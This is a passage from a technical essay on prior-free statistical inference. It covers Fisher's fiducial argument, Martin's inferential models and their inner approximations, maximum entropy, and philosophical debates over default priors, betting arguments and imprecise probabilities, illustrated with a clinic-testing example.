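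The third step is the doubtful one. Once x is known, e has the single value x − μ, which is unknown only because μ is. Liu and Martin (2018), in *Frameworks for prior-free posterior probabilistic inference*, argue that still treating e as normal requires information that is in neither the model nor the data, and conclude that fiducial inference is not really free of a prior. Fisher himself once admitted that he did not yet understand what fiducial probability does.

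The argument can also give several answers to one question. *Inferential Models* considers n pairs of normal variables with means of 0, variances of 1 and an unknown correlation ρ. The data reduce to two numbers,

Q₁ = (1 + ρ)U₁ and Q₂ = (1 − ρ)U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are independent chi-squared variables with n degrees of freedom. In a simulated set of 20 pairs with ρ = 0.45, Q₁ was 30.60 and Q₂ was 10.52. Applying Fisher's steps to the equation for Q₁ gives ρ a median of 0.58, along with a 24% probability of exceeding 1, which is impossible for a correlation. The equation for Q₂ gives a median of 0.46. Nothing in the fiducial argument determines how to combine the two.

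Martin lists three early problems with the theory. Lindley proved in 1958 that it agrees with Bayes's theorem only in location models and models that can be transformed into them, and Arthur Dempster found further inconsistencies in 1963. In the same year, Buehler and Feddersen found a problem even in the ordinary t interval. With two measurements, the interval between them has a fiducial probability of 50% of containing the mean. Buehler and Feddersen showed that among data sets whose average is no further from zero than three-quarters of the gap between the measurements, the interval contains the mean more than 51.8% of the time, whatever the true mean and variance. If the mean is zero, the figure is about 80%. Someone who always offers even odds on the interval will therefore lose money to an opponent who bets on it only in these cases. The posterior under the default prior 1/σ also gives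 the interval a probability of 50%, so it has the same weakness.

### Generalised fiducial inference and confidence distributions

Fisher's idea has two main modern successors. One is generalised fiducial inference, which the statistician Jan Hannig developed from 2009. It applies the third step to any equation that expresses data in terms of parameters and random errors. Liu and Martin acknowledge that it often does well in small samples, but they describe the result as essentially a Bayesian posterior whose prior may depend on the data, so a user still has to check its coverage in each new model.

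A confidence distribution is Fisher's distribution with a weaker interpretation. For a single parameter, its quantiles are confidence bounds, so the value with 95% of the distribution below it is an upper bound with 95% coverage. The definition guarantees nothing about other probabilities computed from the distribution. Tore Schweder and Nils Hjort, who helped develop the theory, advise against joint confidence distributions for several parameters because these could easily mislead users.

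Martin (2023), in *Fiducial inference viewed through a possibility-theoretic inferential model lens*, argues that Fisher wanted probabilities for hypotheses in general, not just confidence limits, and wanted them without a prior. Martin thinks this is possible, but only with imprecise probabilities. He attributes some of the resistance to this view to statisticians' preoccupation with confidence limits, which can be computed without imprecise probabilities.

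### From likelihood to upper and lower probabilities

Expressing total ignorance by updating every possible prior fails because the posterior probabilities of a hypothesis still range from 0 to 1 whatever the data are. Martin instead builds an inferential model from the likelihood in three steps.

**Rank the parameter values.** The relative likelihood of θ is its likelihood divided by the highest likelihood of any value:

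R(x, θ) = p(x | θ) / max p(x | t), where the maximum is over all t

The relative likelihood equals 1 at the best-fitting value and is lower elsewhere. But a relative likelihood of 0.1 may occur often in one model and rarely in another, so the ranking needs a common scale.

**Turn the ranking into a p-value.** For each θ, calculate how often data generated with that θ would fit it as badly as the observed data do, or worse:

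π_x(θ) = Pr_θ{ R(X, θ) ≤ R(x, θ) }

The upper probability of a hypothesis H is the largest value of π_x(θ) for θ in H. The lower probability of H is 1 minus the upper probability of its negation. A hypothesis is therefore as plausible as the most plausible value it contains, regardless of how many other values it contains.

Validity requires that a true hypothesis rarely gets a low upper probability. If H is true, it contains the true value θ, so its upper probability is at least π_x(θ). The upper probability can therefore be α or less only if π_x(θ) ≤ α. π_x(θ) is the distribution function of R(X, θ) evaluated at the observed R, and a random variable put through its own distribution function is at most α with probability at most α.

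Any true hypothesis can get an upper probability of α or less only when π_x(θ) ≤ α. The chance that this happens to any of them is therefore at most α, even if the analyst looks at the data before choosing which hypotheses to examine.

### One normal observation

Suppose that x is a single measurement of θ with normal error of standard deviation 1. The relative likelihood is exp(−(x − θ)²/2), which falls as θ moves away from x, so

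π_x(θ) = Pr(|Z| ≥ |x − θ|) = 2[1 − Φ(|x − θ|)]

This is the ordinary two-sided p-value. If x = 1.5, the inferential model and the flat-prior posterior give:

| Hypothesis | Lower probability | Upper probability | Flat-prior posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ is above 0 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.93 |
| θ is between 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| θ is not between 1.4 and 1.6 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The last row shows how the method avoids false confidence. The lower probability is zero because the best-fitting value, 1.5, lies outside the hypothesis.

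*Inferential Models* derives the same numbers in a way that shows how its method differs from Fisher's. The error e took a particular, unseen value when the measurement was made. Fisher turns the distribution of e into a distribution for θ and calculates probabilities from it. In *Inferential Models*, the analyst instead tries to cover the unseen value with a random interval from −|Z′| to |Z′|, where Z′ is a new standard normal variable. This interval gives a random set of values for θ. The lower probability of a hypothesis is the chance that the set lies entirely inside the hypothesis, and the upper probability is the chance that the two overlap.

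### Drawing an ordinary distribution from the inferential model

Martin doesn't expect statisticians to give up ordinary probability soon, so in June 2025 he offered objective Bayesians a compromise at O'Bayes, the biennial meeting of their section of the International Society for Bayesian Analysis. He revised the paper, *No-prior Bayes reIMagined*, in June 2026.

An inferential model is compatible with many ordinary probability distributions, namely all those that never give a hypothesis more than its upper probability. Let C_α be the set of values with π_x(θ) ≥ α, which is a confidence set with coverage of at least 1 − α. A distribution is compatible exactly when it gives every C_α a probability of at least 1 − α. Martin looks for the most spread-out compatible distributions, which give every C_α a probability of exactly 1 − α, and calls them inner probabilistic approximations. His recommended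 version draws values of θ in two steps:

1. Draw a level α uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Draw θ uniformly from the boundary of C_α.

For one normal measurement, the boundary of C_α is two points equally far from x. The first step gives this distance the distribution of |Z|, and the second picks one of the two points at random. The result is a normal distribution centred at x with standard deviation 1, the same as the flat-prior posterior.

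### What the approximation keeps

The sets C_α keep their exact coverage when the data are continuous, and their probabilities now equal their confidence levels. In large samples, the recommended distribution approaches the same normal distribution as a Bayesian posterior does.

Martin also proves that the right Haar posterior is an inner approximation in models with group symmetry, such as those that keep the same form after a change of units. In these models, the relative likelihood ranks values of θ in the same order as the posterior density measured against the right Haar prior, and the standardised errors have the same distribution in the posterior as over repeated data. The p-value of θ therefore equals the posterior probability of all values that fit no better than θ, so C_α has posterior probability exactly 1 − α.

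However, there can be several inner approximations, and some can be better than others. Martin's example is equivalent to seven exponential lifetimes that add up to 14, so the estimated mean lifetime is 2. The posterior from the prior 1/θ gives a 45% probability that the true mean is below the estimate, while Martin's recommended distribution gives 50%. Whatever the true mean is, it is below the estimate in 45% of data sets, so the default prior is better calibrated here than the version without a prior. This can happen even though both distributions give every C_α its stated probability, because an inner approximation has to match only those sets, not one-sided bounds.

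### What the approximation loses

An inner approximation with a density is still an ordinary probability distribution, so the false confidence theorem applies to it. The flat-prior posterior in Stein's example is an inner approximation, and it failed badly for the squared length.

Martin explains the problem through confidence sets. Suppose we want a function φ of θ and convert every value in C_α into its φ. If C_α contains the true θ, the converted set must contain the true φ. But the converted set may contain the true φ even when C_α misses the true θ, because different values of θ can give the same φ. The probability of the converted set can therefore exceed 1 − α, and the posterior for φ is then too concentrated to match the confidence sets.

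He illustrates this with 25 simulated directions, such as wind directions, with an unknown mean direction θ. The converted sets have their stated probabilities under the posterior for cos θ, but higher probabilities under the posterior for cos(1.5θ), because widely separated directions then produce the same value.

The solution is to build a separate inferential model for φ and derive a distribution from it. As with reference priors, the distribution then depends on which parameter is of interest.

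Some questions have no inner approximation. If the data cannot rule out any value of a ratio, the ratio's 95% confidence set may be the whole real line. Every probability distribution gives the whole line a probability of 100%, so none can give it 95%.

### Martin's answer to the Behrens–Fisher problem

Martin removes the nuisance parameters before calculating p-values for δ. For each possible δ, he finds the highest likelihood over all values of the other parameters and divides it by the overall maximum. He then turns this ratio, the profile relative likelihood, into a p-value function for δ and draws an inner approximation.

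In the simulation with 3 and 20 measurements, the 90% interval from this distribution had 90.4% coverage and an average length of 2.71. It was 17% shorter than the right Haar interval, and its coverage was the closest to 90% of the four methods. Martin also applied the method to commuting times on two routes, with 5 trips on one and 11 on the other. The resulting distribution was similar to both default posteriors, but a little more spread out than the one from Jeffreys's general rule.

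Martin calls the new intervals exact, but the simulated interval is too short to be the one the validity proof covers. The distribution of the profile relative likelihood depends on the unknown ratio of the variances, so a coverage guarantee must hold for every ratio. If the larger group had almost no variance, its measurements would determine μ₂ almost exactly, and nearly all the uncertainty about δ would come from the three measurements in the smaller group. To guarantee coverage in that case, the interval must be at least as long as the t interval from those three measurements, which has length 2 × 2.92 × S₁/√3. This length averages 2.99 in Martin's setting, compared with the reported 2.71. The new method may still have good coverage at other variance ratios, but a simulation at one ratio cannot show that.

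An earlier inferential model does guarantee coverage at every ratio. It uses a bound that P. L. Hsu proved in 1938: large values of |T| are never more common than under a t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the size of the smaller group. The interval is

x̄₂ − x̄₁ ± t √(S₁²/n₁ + S₂²/n₂)

where t comes from that distribution. *Inferential Models* notes that no smaller fixed multiplier would keep the guarantee. The price in Martin's setting is an average length of about 3.6 and coverage of about 96.5%, well above the required 90%.

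The guaranteed interval can be narrower than the default posterior's. With two measurements per group, its formula has √(S₁² + S₂²) where the default interval's has S₁ + S₂, so it is narrower in every data set. When S₁ = S₂, it is 29% narrower.

### The costs of doing without a prior

The direct way to compute the posterior is to simulate many data sets at every point on a grid of parameter values. With four parameters and 100 values of each, the grid has 100 million points. Martin (2025), in *An efficient Monte Carlo method for valid prior-free possibilistic statistical inference*, replaces the grid with ellipsoids around the best estimate. For each confidence level, an algorithm stretches an ellipsoid until it just encloses the confidence set, then draws parameter values from its surface. In one application with a small, censored data set, the algorithm took seconds, while the grid method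 was impractical. The ellipsoids give conservative results, but they cannot enclose a confidence set that extends to infinity.

The relative likelihood is a natural way to rank parameter values, but other rankings also give valid answers. With x = 1.5, this two-sided ranking gives "θ is above 0" a lower probability of 0.87. Ranking by the one-sided p-value raises it to 0.93, the same as the flat-prior posterior, but then the model can never give evidence that θ is below some limit. An analyst still has to choose a ranking, just as they would have to choose a default prior, but a poor ranking makes the answers less informative without making them invalid.

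**Nuisance parameters.** An analyst can also build an inferential model for all the parameters and then maximise over the nuisance parameters. This is always valid but often too cautious, so Martin prefers the profile likelihood. When the profile likelihood's distribution depends on the nuisance parameters, as it does for δ, the analyst must either allow for every possible value of them or give up the exact guarantee.

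The likelihood ranking gives less definite answers than a posterior. It assigns a lower probability of zero to any hypothesis that excludes the best-fitting value. For "θ is between 0 and 1" in the normal example, it gives a range from 0 to 0.62, while the posterior gives 0.24. Someone who has to place a bet or choose a treatment needs a further rule for acting on such a range. Martin proposes calculating the highest expected loss that the upper probabilities allow for each action, then choosing the action for which it is lowest.

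## Should a default posterior guide belief?

The doctor at the new clinic started from even odds and told a patient who had tested positive that the probability of illness was 90%. Many default posteriors have better support than this one, but with any of them, people can ask whether they should believe a conclusion as strongly as the posterior indicates. Those who answer differently mostly disagree about what a prior is supposed to be.

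### Defaults as agreed conventions

Berger distinguishes four claims that an objective Bayesian might make, from strongest to weakest. The first is that there is a single coherent and objective method for learning from data, which Jeffreys and Jaynes sought. The second is that each combination of model and question has a best way to communicate the uncertainty. The third is that statisticians should adopt certain priors by agreement, and the fourth is that default priors are a loose collection of useful tools. Berger thinks that such a single method is unattainable, but that statisticians can often find a best prior for a specific question. For most testing problems, he expects that they will have to settle for priors chosen by agreement.

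The case for agreement is largely practical. Scientists want statisticians to give them results that do not depend on anyone's opinion. A drug regulator, for example, has reason to avoid the priors of the scientists who know a new drug best, because most of them work for the company that makes it. Berger calls this demand for the appearance of objectivity both the heart and the superficiality of the objective Bayesian position.

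*Non-informative priors do not exist* (Irony and Singpurwalla, 1997) is a dialogue with Bernardo about what such priors mean. Bernardo says that every prior reflects some knowledge, so a default prior does not describe ignorance. A reference posterior describes what someone could conclude if the data dominated their prior knowledge. Bernardo would not systematically bet on reference posteriors, because he interprets probability as personal belief and reference priors do not describe personal beliefs.

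On this defence, the default posterior answers a "what if" question, which makes it a useful benchmark. If the doctor's own posterior is far from it, she knows that her prior matters a great deal. But the calculation gives the patient a reason to believe the 90% only if even odds were a reasonable starting point, and agreement among statisticians doesn't make them so. A record of good performance could give the patient a different reason, and Berger relies on performance as well as agreement.

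### Maximum entropy and the loaded die

Jaynes held that two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities, and he proposed a rule for finding them. In his example, a die averages 4.5 over many rolls, whereas a fair die averages 3.5. The problem is to assign a probability to each face, knowing nothing else about the die.

Many distributions have this average. A die that always shows 4 or 5, equally often, is one of them, but adopting it would rule out a six without any evidence. Jaynes chose the distribution with the highest entropy:

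H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one face is certain and highest when all faces are equally likely. If we maximise it while keeping the average at 4.5, the probability of face i is proportional to xⁱ for some constant x. The average fixes x at about 1.449, which gives:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5.4% | 7.9% | 11.4% | 16.5% | 24.0% | 34.7% |

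One argument for this rule is based on counting sequences of rolls. In N rolls, about e^(NH) sequences have the frequencies pᵢ, so the frequencies with the highest entropy can arise in the most ways. In 100 rolls, they can arise in roughly e^161 ways, compared with e^69 for the die that shows only 4 and 5.

Another argument for the probabilities in the table is that they limit how badly a forecaster can expect to do. Suppose the forecaster receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability they gave to the face that comes up. With the table's probabilities, the expected penalty is 1.61 for every die that averages 4.5. Any other forecast has a higher expected penalty for at least one such die.

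The philosopher Jon Williamson defends a modern version of objective Bayesianism. On his account, degrees of belief should follow the rules of probability, fit the evidence about frequencies, and otherwise be as even as possible, which means maximizing entropy. These requirements determine rational degrees of belief, at least when the number of possibilities is finite. For a continuous quantity, entropy depends on the choice of scale, so the problem of van Fraassen's cubes returns.

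Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony published a serious objection in 1971. The die shows a simple version of it. Before we know the average, the rule gives every face a probability of 1/6, so "1 or 6" is as probable as "2 or 5". Once we learn that the average is 4.5, "1 or 6" has a probability of 40% and "2 or 5" only 32%. The change is in the same direction for every average except 3.5, because

x + x⁶ − x² − x⁵ = x(1 − x)(1 − x⁴)

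which is positive for every positive x except 1. Someone who is about to learn the average can therefore predict which way their opinion will move. This can't happen under Bayes's theorem, where a prior probability is always the average of the posteriors that the person expects.

Williamson accepts the conflict and gives up Bayes's theorem as the general rule for updating beliefs. Instead, a person adds new evidence to the constraints and maximises entropy again. This avoids the contradiction, but his approach can no longer justify posteriors that come from Bayes's theorem.

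To incorporate evidence about frequencies, Williamson's approach takes a confidence interval for the chance of success and selects the value in it closest to 1/2. After 5 successes in 30 trials, the observed proportion is 0.17, but a 95% interval gives about 0.34 and a 99% interval about 0.40. The result therefore depends on the confidence level, which neither the evidence nor maximum entropy determines.

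### The subjectivist objection

Bruno de Finetti wrote that "probability does not exist", meaning that it exists only as someone's opinion. His representation theorem shows how a prior can express an opinion even when the parameter seems abstract. Suppose a person's probability for a sequence of successes and failures of any length depends only on the number of successes and not on their order. De Finetti proved that this person's predictions are the same as if an unknown θ came from some prior and each trial then succeeded independently with probability θ. The predictions determine the prior, so a default prior either matches what the person expects or contradicts it.

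Bernardo cites the same theorem in the dialogue to show that a rational person must have a prior, but concedes that it does not determine which one. Subjectivists can therefore still object to default priors. Dennis Lindley, whose 1965 textbook used default priors, later became one of their best-known critics. He objected that a prior should describe what someone knows about a quantity, which doesn't depend on the experiment used to measure it. Michael Goldstein, another subjectivist, asks what a posterior could mean if nobody held the prior it came from.

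Berger replies that the subjectivist ideal is out of reach. He once worked on a fuel economy analysis with about 3,000 parameters. Many of them had effectively no data, so the team had to obtain priors from engineers. The engineers understood statistics and received extensive training, but their first distributions were much too narrow, and different engineers' distributions almost never overlapped.

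Even a careful interview with an expert yields only a few features of a prior, and the analyst fills in the rest. Fitting a curve to the expert's percentiles for θ will almost certainly give a different prior from working backwards from the same expert's predictions. Real subjective analyses are therefore incoherent too. This is a strong reply to anyone who claims that subjective methods are coherent in practice, but it doesn't answer Goldstein, because the failings of experts do not give meaning to a prior that nobody holds.

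*False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* proposes testing whether people believe their priors by asking whether they would bet on them and whether they would dismiss a hypothesis because its prior probability is low. For people who would do both, the posterior offers some protection, because data seldom make a hypothesis they consider far-fetched look likely. Posterior probabilities average out to the prior probability, so they are rarely many times larger than it. In the earlier example of 100 million conjunctions, the prior probability of a collision was one in a million, so the posterior can exceed 1 in 10,000 in at most 1% of cases.

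The same fact is a worry for someone who chose the prior only because it was wide, since no evidence supports the low prior probability of a collision. The paper then overstates what this inequality implies by attributing false confidence to it. The inequality describes an average over all conjunctions, and real collisions hardly affect that average. Accurate tracking would still raise the posterior probability of a real collision close to 1.

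### A theorem with a missing premise

Fraser objects to the logic of default posteriors. Bayes's theorem takes two distributions, the prior and the model, and returns a third, which describes reality only if both inputs do. If an analyst has no prior and invents one, Fraser says, the theorem "produces no probabilities". In *Rejoinder*, Fraser (2011) compares this to a mathematician who makes up a missing premise and still expects the conclusion to hold.

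Fraser then imagines an oracle who can see the true value of θ in a long series of studies. The oracle would find that 95% lower confidence bounds are below the true value 95% of the time, whatever the true values are, whereas posterior bounds usually achieve that rate only if the true values follow the chosen prior. Fraser calls this a poor trade-off.

Robert replies that a prior is a reference measure for making probability statements about θ, not a description of reality, and that a credible interval is correct relative to the posterior it comes from. This view is consistent, but it makes correctness very easy to achieve. The doctor's 90% is correct given even prior odds, and 8% would be equally correct given a prior disease rate of 1%.

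Zhang (2011), in another discussion of Fraser's paper, criticizes the alternative of relying on coverage alone, because coverage is easy to achieve. A method that ignored the data and reported every possible value 95% of the time and no value the other 5% would have exactly 95% coverage but be useless.

Zhang also shows that the confidence method in Fraser's paper can waste information. Suppose that θ is either 0 or 1. If θ = 0, the measurement is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. If θ = 1, it is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. A measurement of 1 is about 100 times as probable under θ = 1 as under θ = 0. Yet the 95% confidence set contains both values, because a measurement of 1 is unremarkable under either hypothesis taken alone. A better set with the same coverage leaves out θ = 0 whenever the measurement is very close to 1.

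This is a fair criticism of that confidence method, but it does not justify using default priors. Martin's inferential model, which ranks hypotheses by relative likelihood, avoids the problem without a prior. When the measurement is within 0.2 of 1, the model gives θ = 0 an upper probability of at most 1.6%.

Fraser is right that Bayes's theorem can't justify a default posterior, but other arguments may support it. For a normal mean with a flat prior, a separate proof shows that the posterior bounds have exact coverage. Fraser's wording allows for this, since he says other theory may offer something where the theorem does not.

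### Martin's argument from reliability

Martin asks what could make the numbers in a default posterior worth believing. His argument has five steps:

1. If there are no prior beliefs, a posterior can't deserve belief as the coherent update of those beliefs.
2. Its numbers can still deserve belief if the method is reliable, meaning that it rarely gives a low probability to a true hypothesis or a high probability to a false one.
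3. Rare events effectively do not happen. If a reliable method gives a hypothesis a low probability, we should therefore infer that the hypothesis is false.
4. By the false confidence theorem, no default posterior with a density is reliable for every hypothesis.
5. We therefore need methods that are reliable for every hypothesis, such as inferential models.

The third step comes from Fisher's reasoning about significance tests. Martin also connects it to Cournot's principle that a model must be wrong if an event named in advance happens despite having practically zero probability under the model.

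### Why demand reliability for every hypothesis?

*False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* accepts that someone with a single question needs the posterior to be reliable only for that question. But a statistician who writes software for others doesn't know what they will ask, and a posterior is attractive because it seems to answer any question about the parameters. The paper argues that if some of those answers are unreliable and the software doesn't warn users, the statistician is responsible for the mistakes that follow.

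Martin also defends applying the standard to claims that θ lies outside some tiny interval. He argues that nothing in the problem justifies ignoring these claims, since the size of a set does not determine whether it contains the true value. This is true, but a high probability for such a claim need not mislead anyone. If we hear that θ is probably not between 1.40 and 1.41, we do not conclude that the data favor some other value.

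The theorem therefore shows only that a default posterior has no general guarantee, which is a narrower conclusion than the fifth step. Particular probabilities from it may still be reliable. For a normal mean with a flat prior, a false claim that θ is above zero gets a posterior probability of 95% or more in at most 5% of data sets. The posterior meets Martin's standard for that question and gives a more definite answer than his likelihood ranking. But the user has to know which questions someone has checked in this way.

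### Does an error rate apply to the case at hand?

Martin (2023), in *Fisher's underworld and the behavioral–statistical reliability balance in scientific inference*, argues that data nobody observed should affect our conclusions because we can't check a posterior probability on its own. The true parameter value usually remains unknown, so nobody can ever show a single posterior probability to be wrong, and this gives the statistician a false sense of security. We can only examine the method, by using the model to calculate how often it would mislead us. Martin adds that the result is a probability like any other and doesn't require real repetitions.

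That is a good reason to check methods. The third step needs further justification because it moves from an error rate to a conclusion about one case. The clinic example shows how this can go wrong. The test is positive in 10% of healthy patients, so after a positive result, Martin's inferential model gives "healthy" an upper probability of 0.1 and "ill" a lower probability of 0.9.

The method is valid, because only 10% of healthy patients test positive. But if 10% of the clinic's patients are ill, half of those who test positive are healthy, so a patient who followed the third step and inferred illness would be wrong half the time. Validity means that few true hypotheses get a low upper probability, but many of the hypotheses that get one may still be true. That proportion depends on how common the disease is.

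Martin would say that a doctor who knows the disease rate should use it, and he has extended his method to include partial prior information. But this doesn't justify the inference when the rate is unknown, because the disease may still be rare. Validity limits how often a method will cast doubt on a true hypothesis, which is a valuable guarantee that a default prior often can't provide. But validity doesn't establish how likely the patient is to be ill, so the lower probability of 0.9 should be interpreted as carefully as the doctor's 90%.

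*From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) makes the related criticism that methods based on confidence provide a rule for accepting or rejecting a hypothesis and so confuse acceptance with belief. A theory that has passed every test so far can have a confidence of 1, which falls to 0 at the first contradiction. According to the paper, only Bayesian probability measures how plausible a theory is between these extremes. But calculating that plausibility still requires a prior, so the criticism does not favour default posteriors.

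Liu and colleagues note that posteriors have a similar problem. If the true value is fixed, no ordinary prior can guarantee calibration, even on average. The doctor and the inferential model both lack the clinic's disease rate.

### What betting arguments show

Bayesians often use bets to argue that degrees of belief should be ordinary probabilities. Suppose that one ticket pays £1 if the patient is ill and another pays £1 if the patient is healthy. A doctor whose degrees of belief are 0.3 and 0.5 would price the tickets at 30p and 50p. If she will buy or sell at those prices, an opponent can buy both for 80p and be sure to collect £1. She can avoid a sure loss only if her prices add up to £1.

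The argument assumes that the doctor has a single price for each ticket, at which she would either buy or sell. But anyone can have two prices, as a bookmaker does. If the doctor will buy the illness ticket only below 30p and sell it only above 80p, nobody can exploit her. These two prices are her lower and upper probabilities. The argument shows that single prices must follow the rules of probability, but it doesn't show that a person must have a single price for everything.

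Someone who bets using a default posterior can also lose on average, even when the posterior is perfectly calibrated. Berger gives the example of one measurement x of a normal mean θ. Almost every objective method gives a probability of 1/2 that θ is below x. Suppose an opponent bets at even odds that θ is below x whenever x is positive, and that θ is above x whenever x is negative. The opponent wins every bet if θ is 0, 66% of them if θ is 1, and 50.1% if θ is 3. The advantage shrinks as θ moves away from zero but never disappears.

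Berger concludes that protection against such bets is too much to ask of a method for communicating information. This seems right, since an exact 50% bound is still a useful report. But someone who accepts this can't use betting to argue that beliefs must be ordinary probabilities. Martin's inferential model gives "θ is below x" a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1, so someone using it would decline the bets.

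Martin uses the betting argument against default posteriors. He imagines a critic who knows the statistician's method and offers bets that are acceptable under the statistician's own probabilities. A method is invulnerable if no such bet has a negative expected value for the statistician, given the available prior information. Martin proves that every invulnerable method is valid. A default posterior is not valid for every hypothesis, so the critic may be able to profit from it.

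However, inferential models fail the same test. When there is no prior information, Martin's definition uses each bet's expected value at the worst possible θ. Suppose θ is 0 and the statistician pays 95p for a £1 ticket on "θ is above 0" whenever the lower probability exceeds 0.95. This happens in 2.5% of data sets, and the statistician loses the 95p each time, so the average loss is 2.4p per data set. Using the flat-prior posterior probability instead, the statistician loses 4.75p on average, because it exceeds 0.95 twice as often.

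Any method that ever gives positive belief to a false hypothesis will fail in this way. In a model where every measurement is possible under every θ, the only invulnerable method gives no positive belief to any hypothesis that could be false. Martin recognises that this standard is too cautious and proposes relaxing it to validity. That may be a reasonable compromise, but the betting argument alone doesn't show why validity should be the standard.

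### Indifference or imprecise belief

Philosophers disagree about whether someone with no evidence should have a precise probability at all. Richard Pettigrew defends the principle of indifference with an argument about accuracy. If the doctor's degree of belief that the patient is ill is c, its squared error is (1 − c)² if the patient is ill and c² if not. The larger of these errors is smallest when c = 1/2. Pettigrew argues that a person who has no evidence yet should minimize the worst-case error in this way.

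The result still depends on how someone lists the possibilities. If the doctor lists "healthy", "mildly ill" and "severely ill", the same reasoning gives each a probability of 1/3. If the test detects both forms equally well, a positive result then makes the probability of illness 95% instead of 90%. One can also ask why a rational person must be so cautious about the worst case.

John Norton argues that no ordinary probability can represent complete ignorance. If we know only that exactly one of A, B and C is true, we have no more reason to believe A than B, and no more reason to believe A than "B or C". We should therefore treat A, B and "B or C" alike, but ordinary probabilities can do this only if C has probability zero. A defender of indifference can reply that "B or C" covers two cases and A only one. But this is a reason to favor "B or C" only if the cases are comparable, and if we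 knew that, we wouldn't be completely ignorant about them.

James Joyce argues that precise probabilities imply more than the evidence supports. Suppose we know nothing about a coin's bias and use a uniform prior. Every number of heads in 100 tosses, from 0 to 100, then has the same probability, so the probability of fewer than 17 heads is 17/101. We would have to consider this slightly more likely than rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce finds it absurd to draw such a fine comparison from no evidence, and recommends using a set of probabilities instead.

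Roger White's best-known argument against such sets of probabilities uses a fair coin. Suppose you have no idea whether some claim is true, so your probability for it ranges from 0 to 1. A friend who knows the answer covers both sides of the coin with labels, writing the correct answer ("true" or "false") on the heads side and the other answer on the tails side. You toss the coin and see "true". The coin has therefore landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so you must give heads and the claim the same probability.

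Your probability for heads was 1/2 before you saw the label. If it now ranges from 0 to 1, looking at the coin has made you completely unsure about a fair toss. Seeing "false" would have had the same effect, so you knew in advance that this would happen. White finds this unacceptable and concludes that your probability for the claim should have been 1/2 from the start.

Joyce replies that the label is relevant evidence because it links the coin to the claim. The arithmetic supports him. If your prior probability for the claim is r, then

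Pr(heads | "true" showing) = (r/2) / (r/2 + (1 − r)/2) = r

Someone who was nearly sure of the claim should now be nearly sure of heads. If no value of r is better supported than any other, then no probability of heads is either. The wider range follows correctly from the set of priors, but it is uncomfortable, because a person with such beliefs who had to bet on heads might prefer not to look at the coin.

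### Why total ignorance cannot learn

A more serious problem with representing ignorance by every possible prior is that it can prevent learning from evidence. The natural way to update a set of priors is to apply Bayes's theorem to each one, which Walley calls the generalised Bayes rule. At the clinic, a positive test multiplies the odds of illness by nine. If the prior odds can be anything from zero to infinity, the posterior odds can be too. Even ten independent positive results would not change that range.

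The same thing happens for any hypothesis that the data do not settle with certainty, because the set always contains some prior too extreme for the data to outweigh. In a passage that Martin quotes, Walley accepts that the rule can give very imprecise results. He considers it the only reasonable strategy for someone who relies on prior assessments alone, but says that other strategies that use further assessments may be equally valid and more precise.

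One solution is to exclude the most stubborn priors, as Walley's model for the bag of marbles does. The model fixes the number of imaginary observations, which amounts to assuming how quickly to learn. Martin's inferential models instead learn without updating a set of priors, so they can reach a lower probability of 0.9 after one positive test, although the clinic example shows the limits of what that 0.9 means.

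Berger calls the case for working with sets of priors compelling in principle. He thinks the approach has not caught on because the sets that are easy to use give ranges too wide for practical work, and narrower sets are hard to compute with. In the clinic example, if the doctor can defend any disease rate from 1% to 50%, the probability of illness after a positive test is between 8% and 90%. That range is too wide to be much help in choosing a treatment, but it shows her that she needs to find out how common the disease is among her patients.
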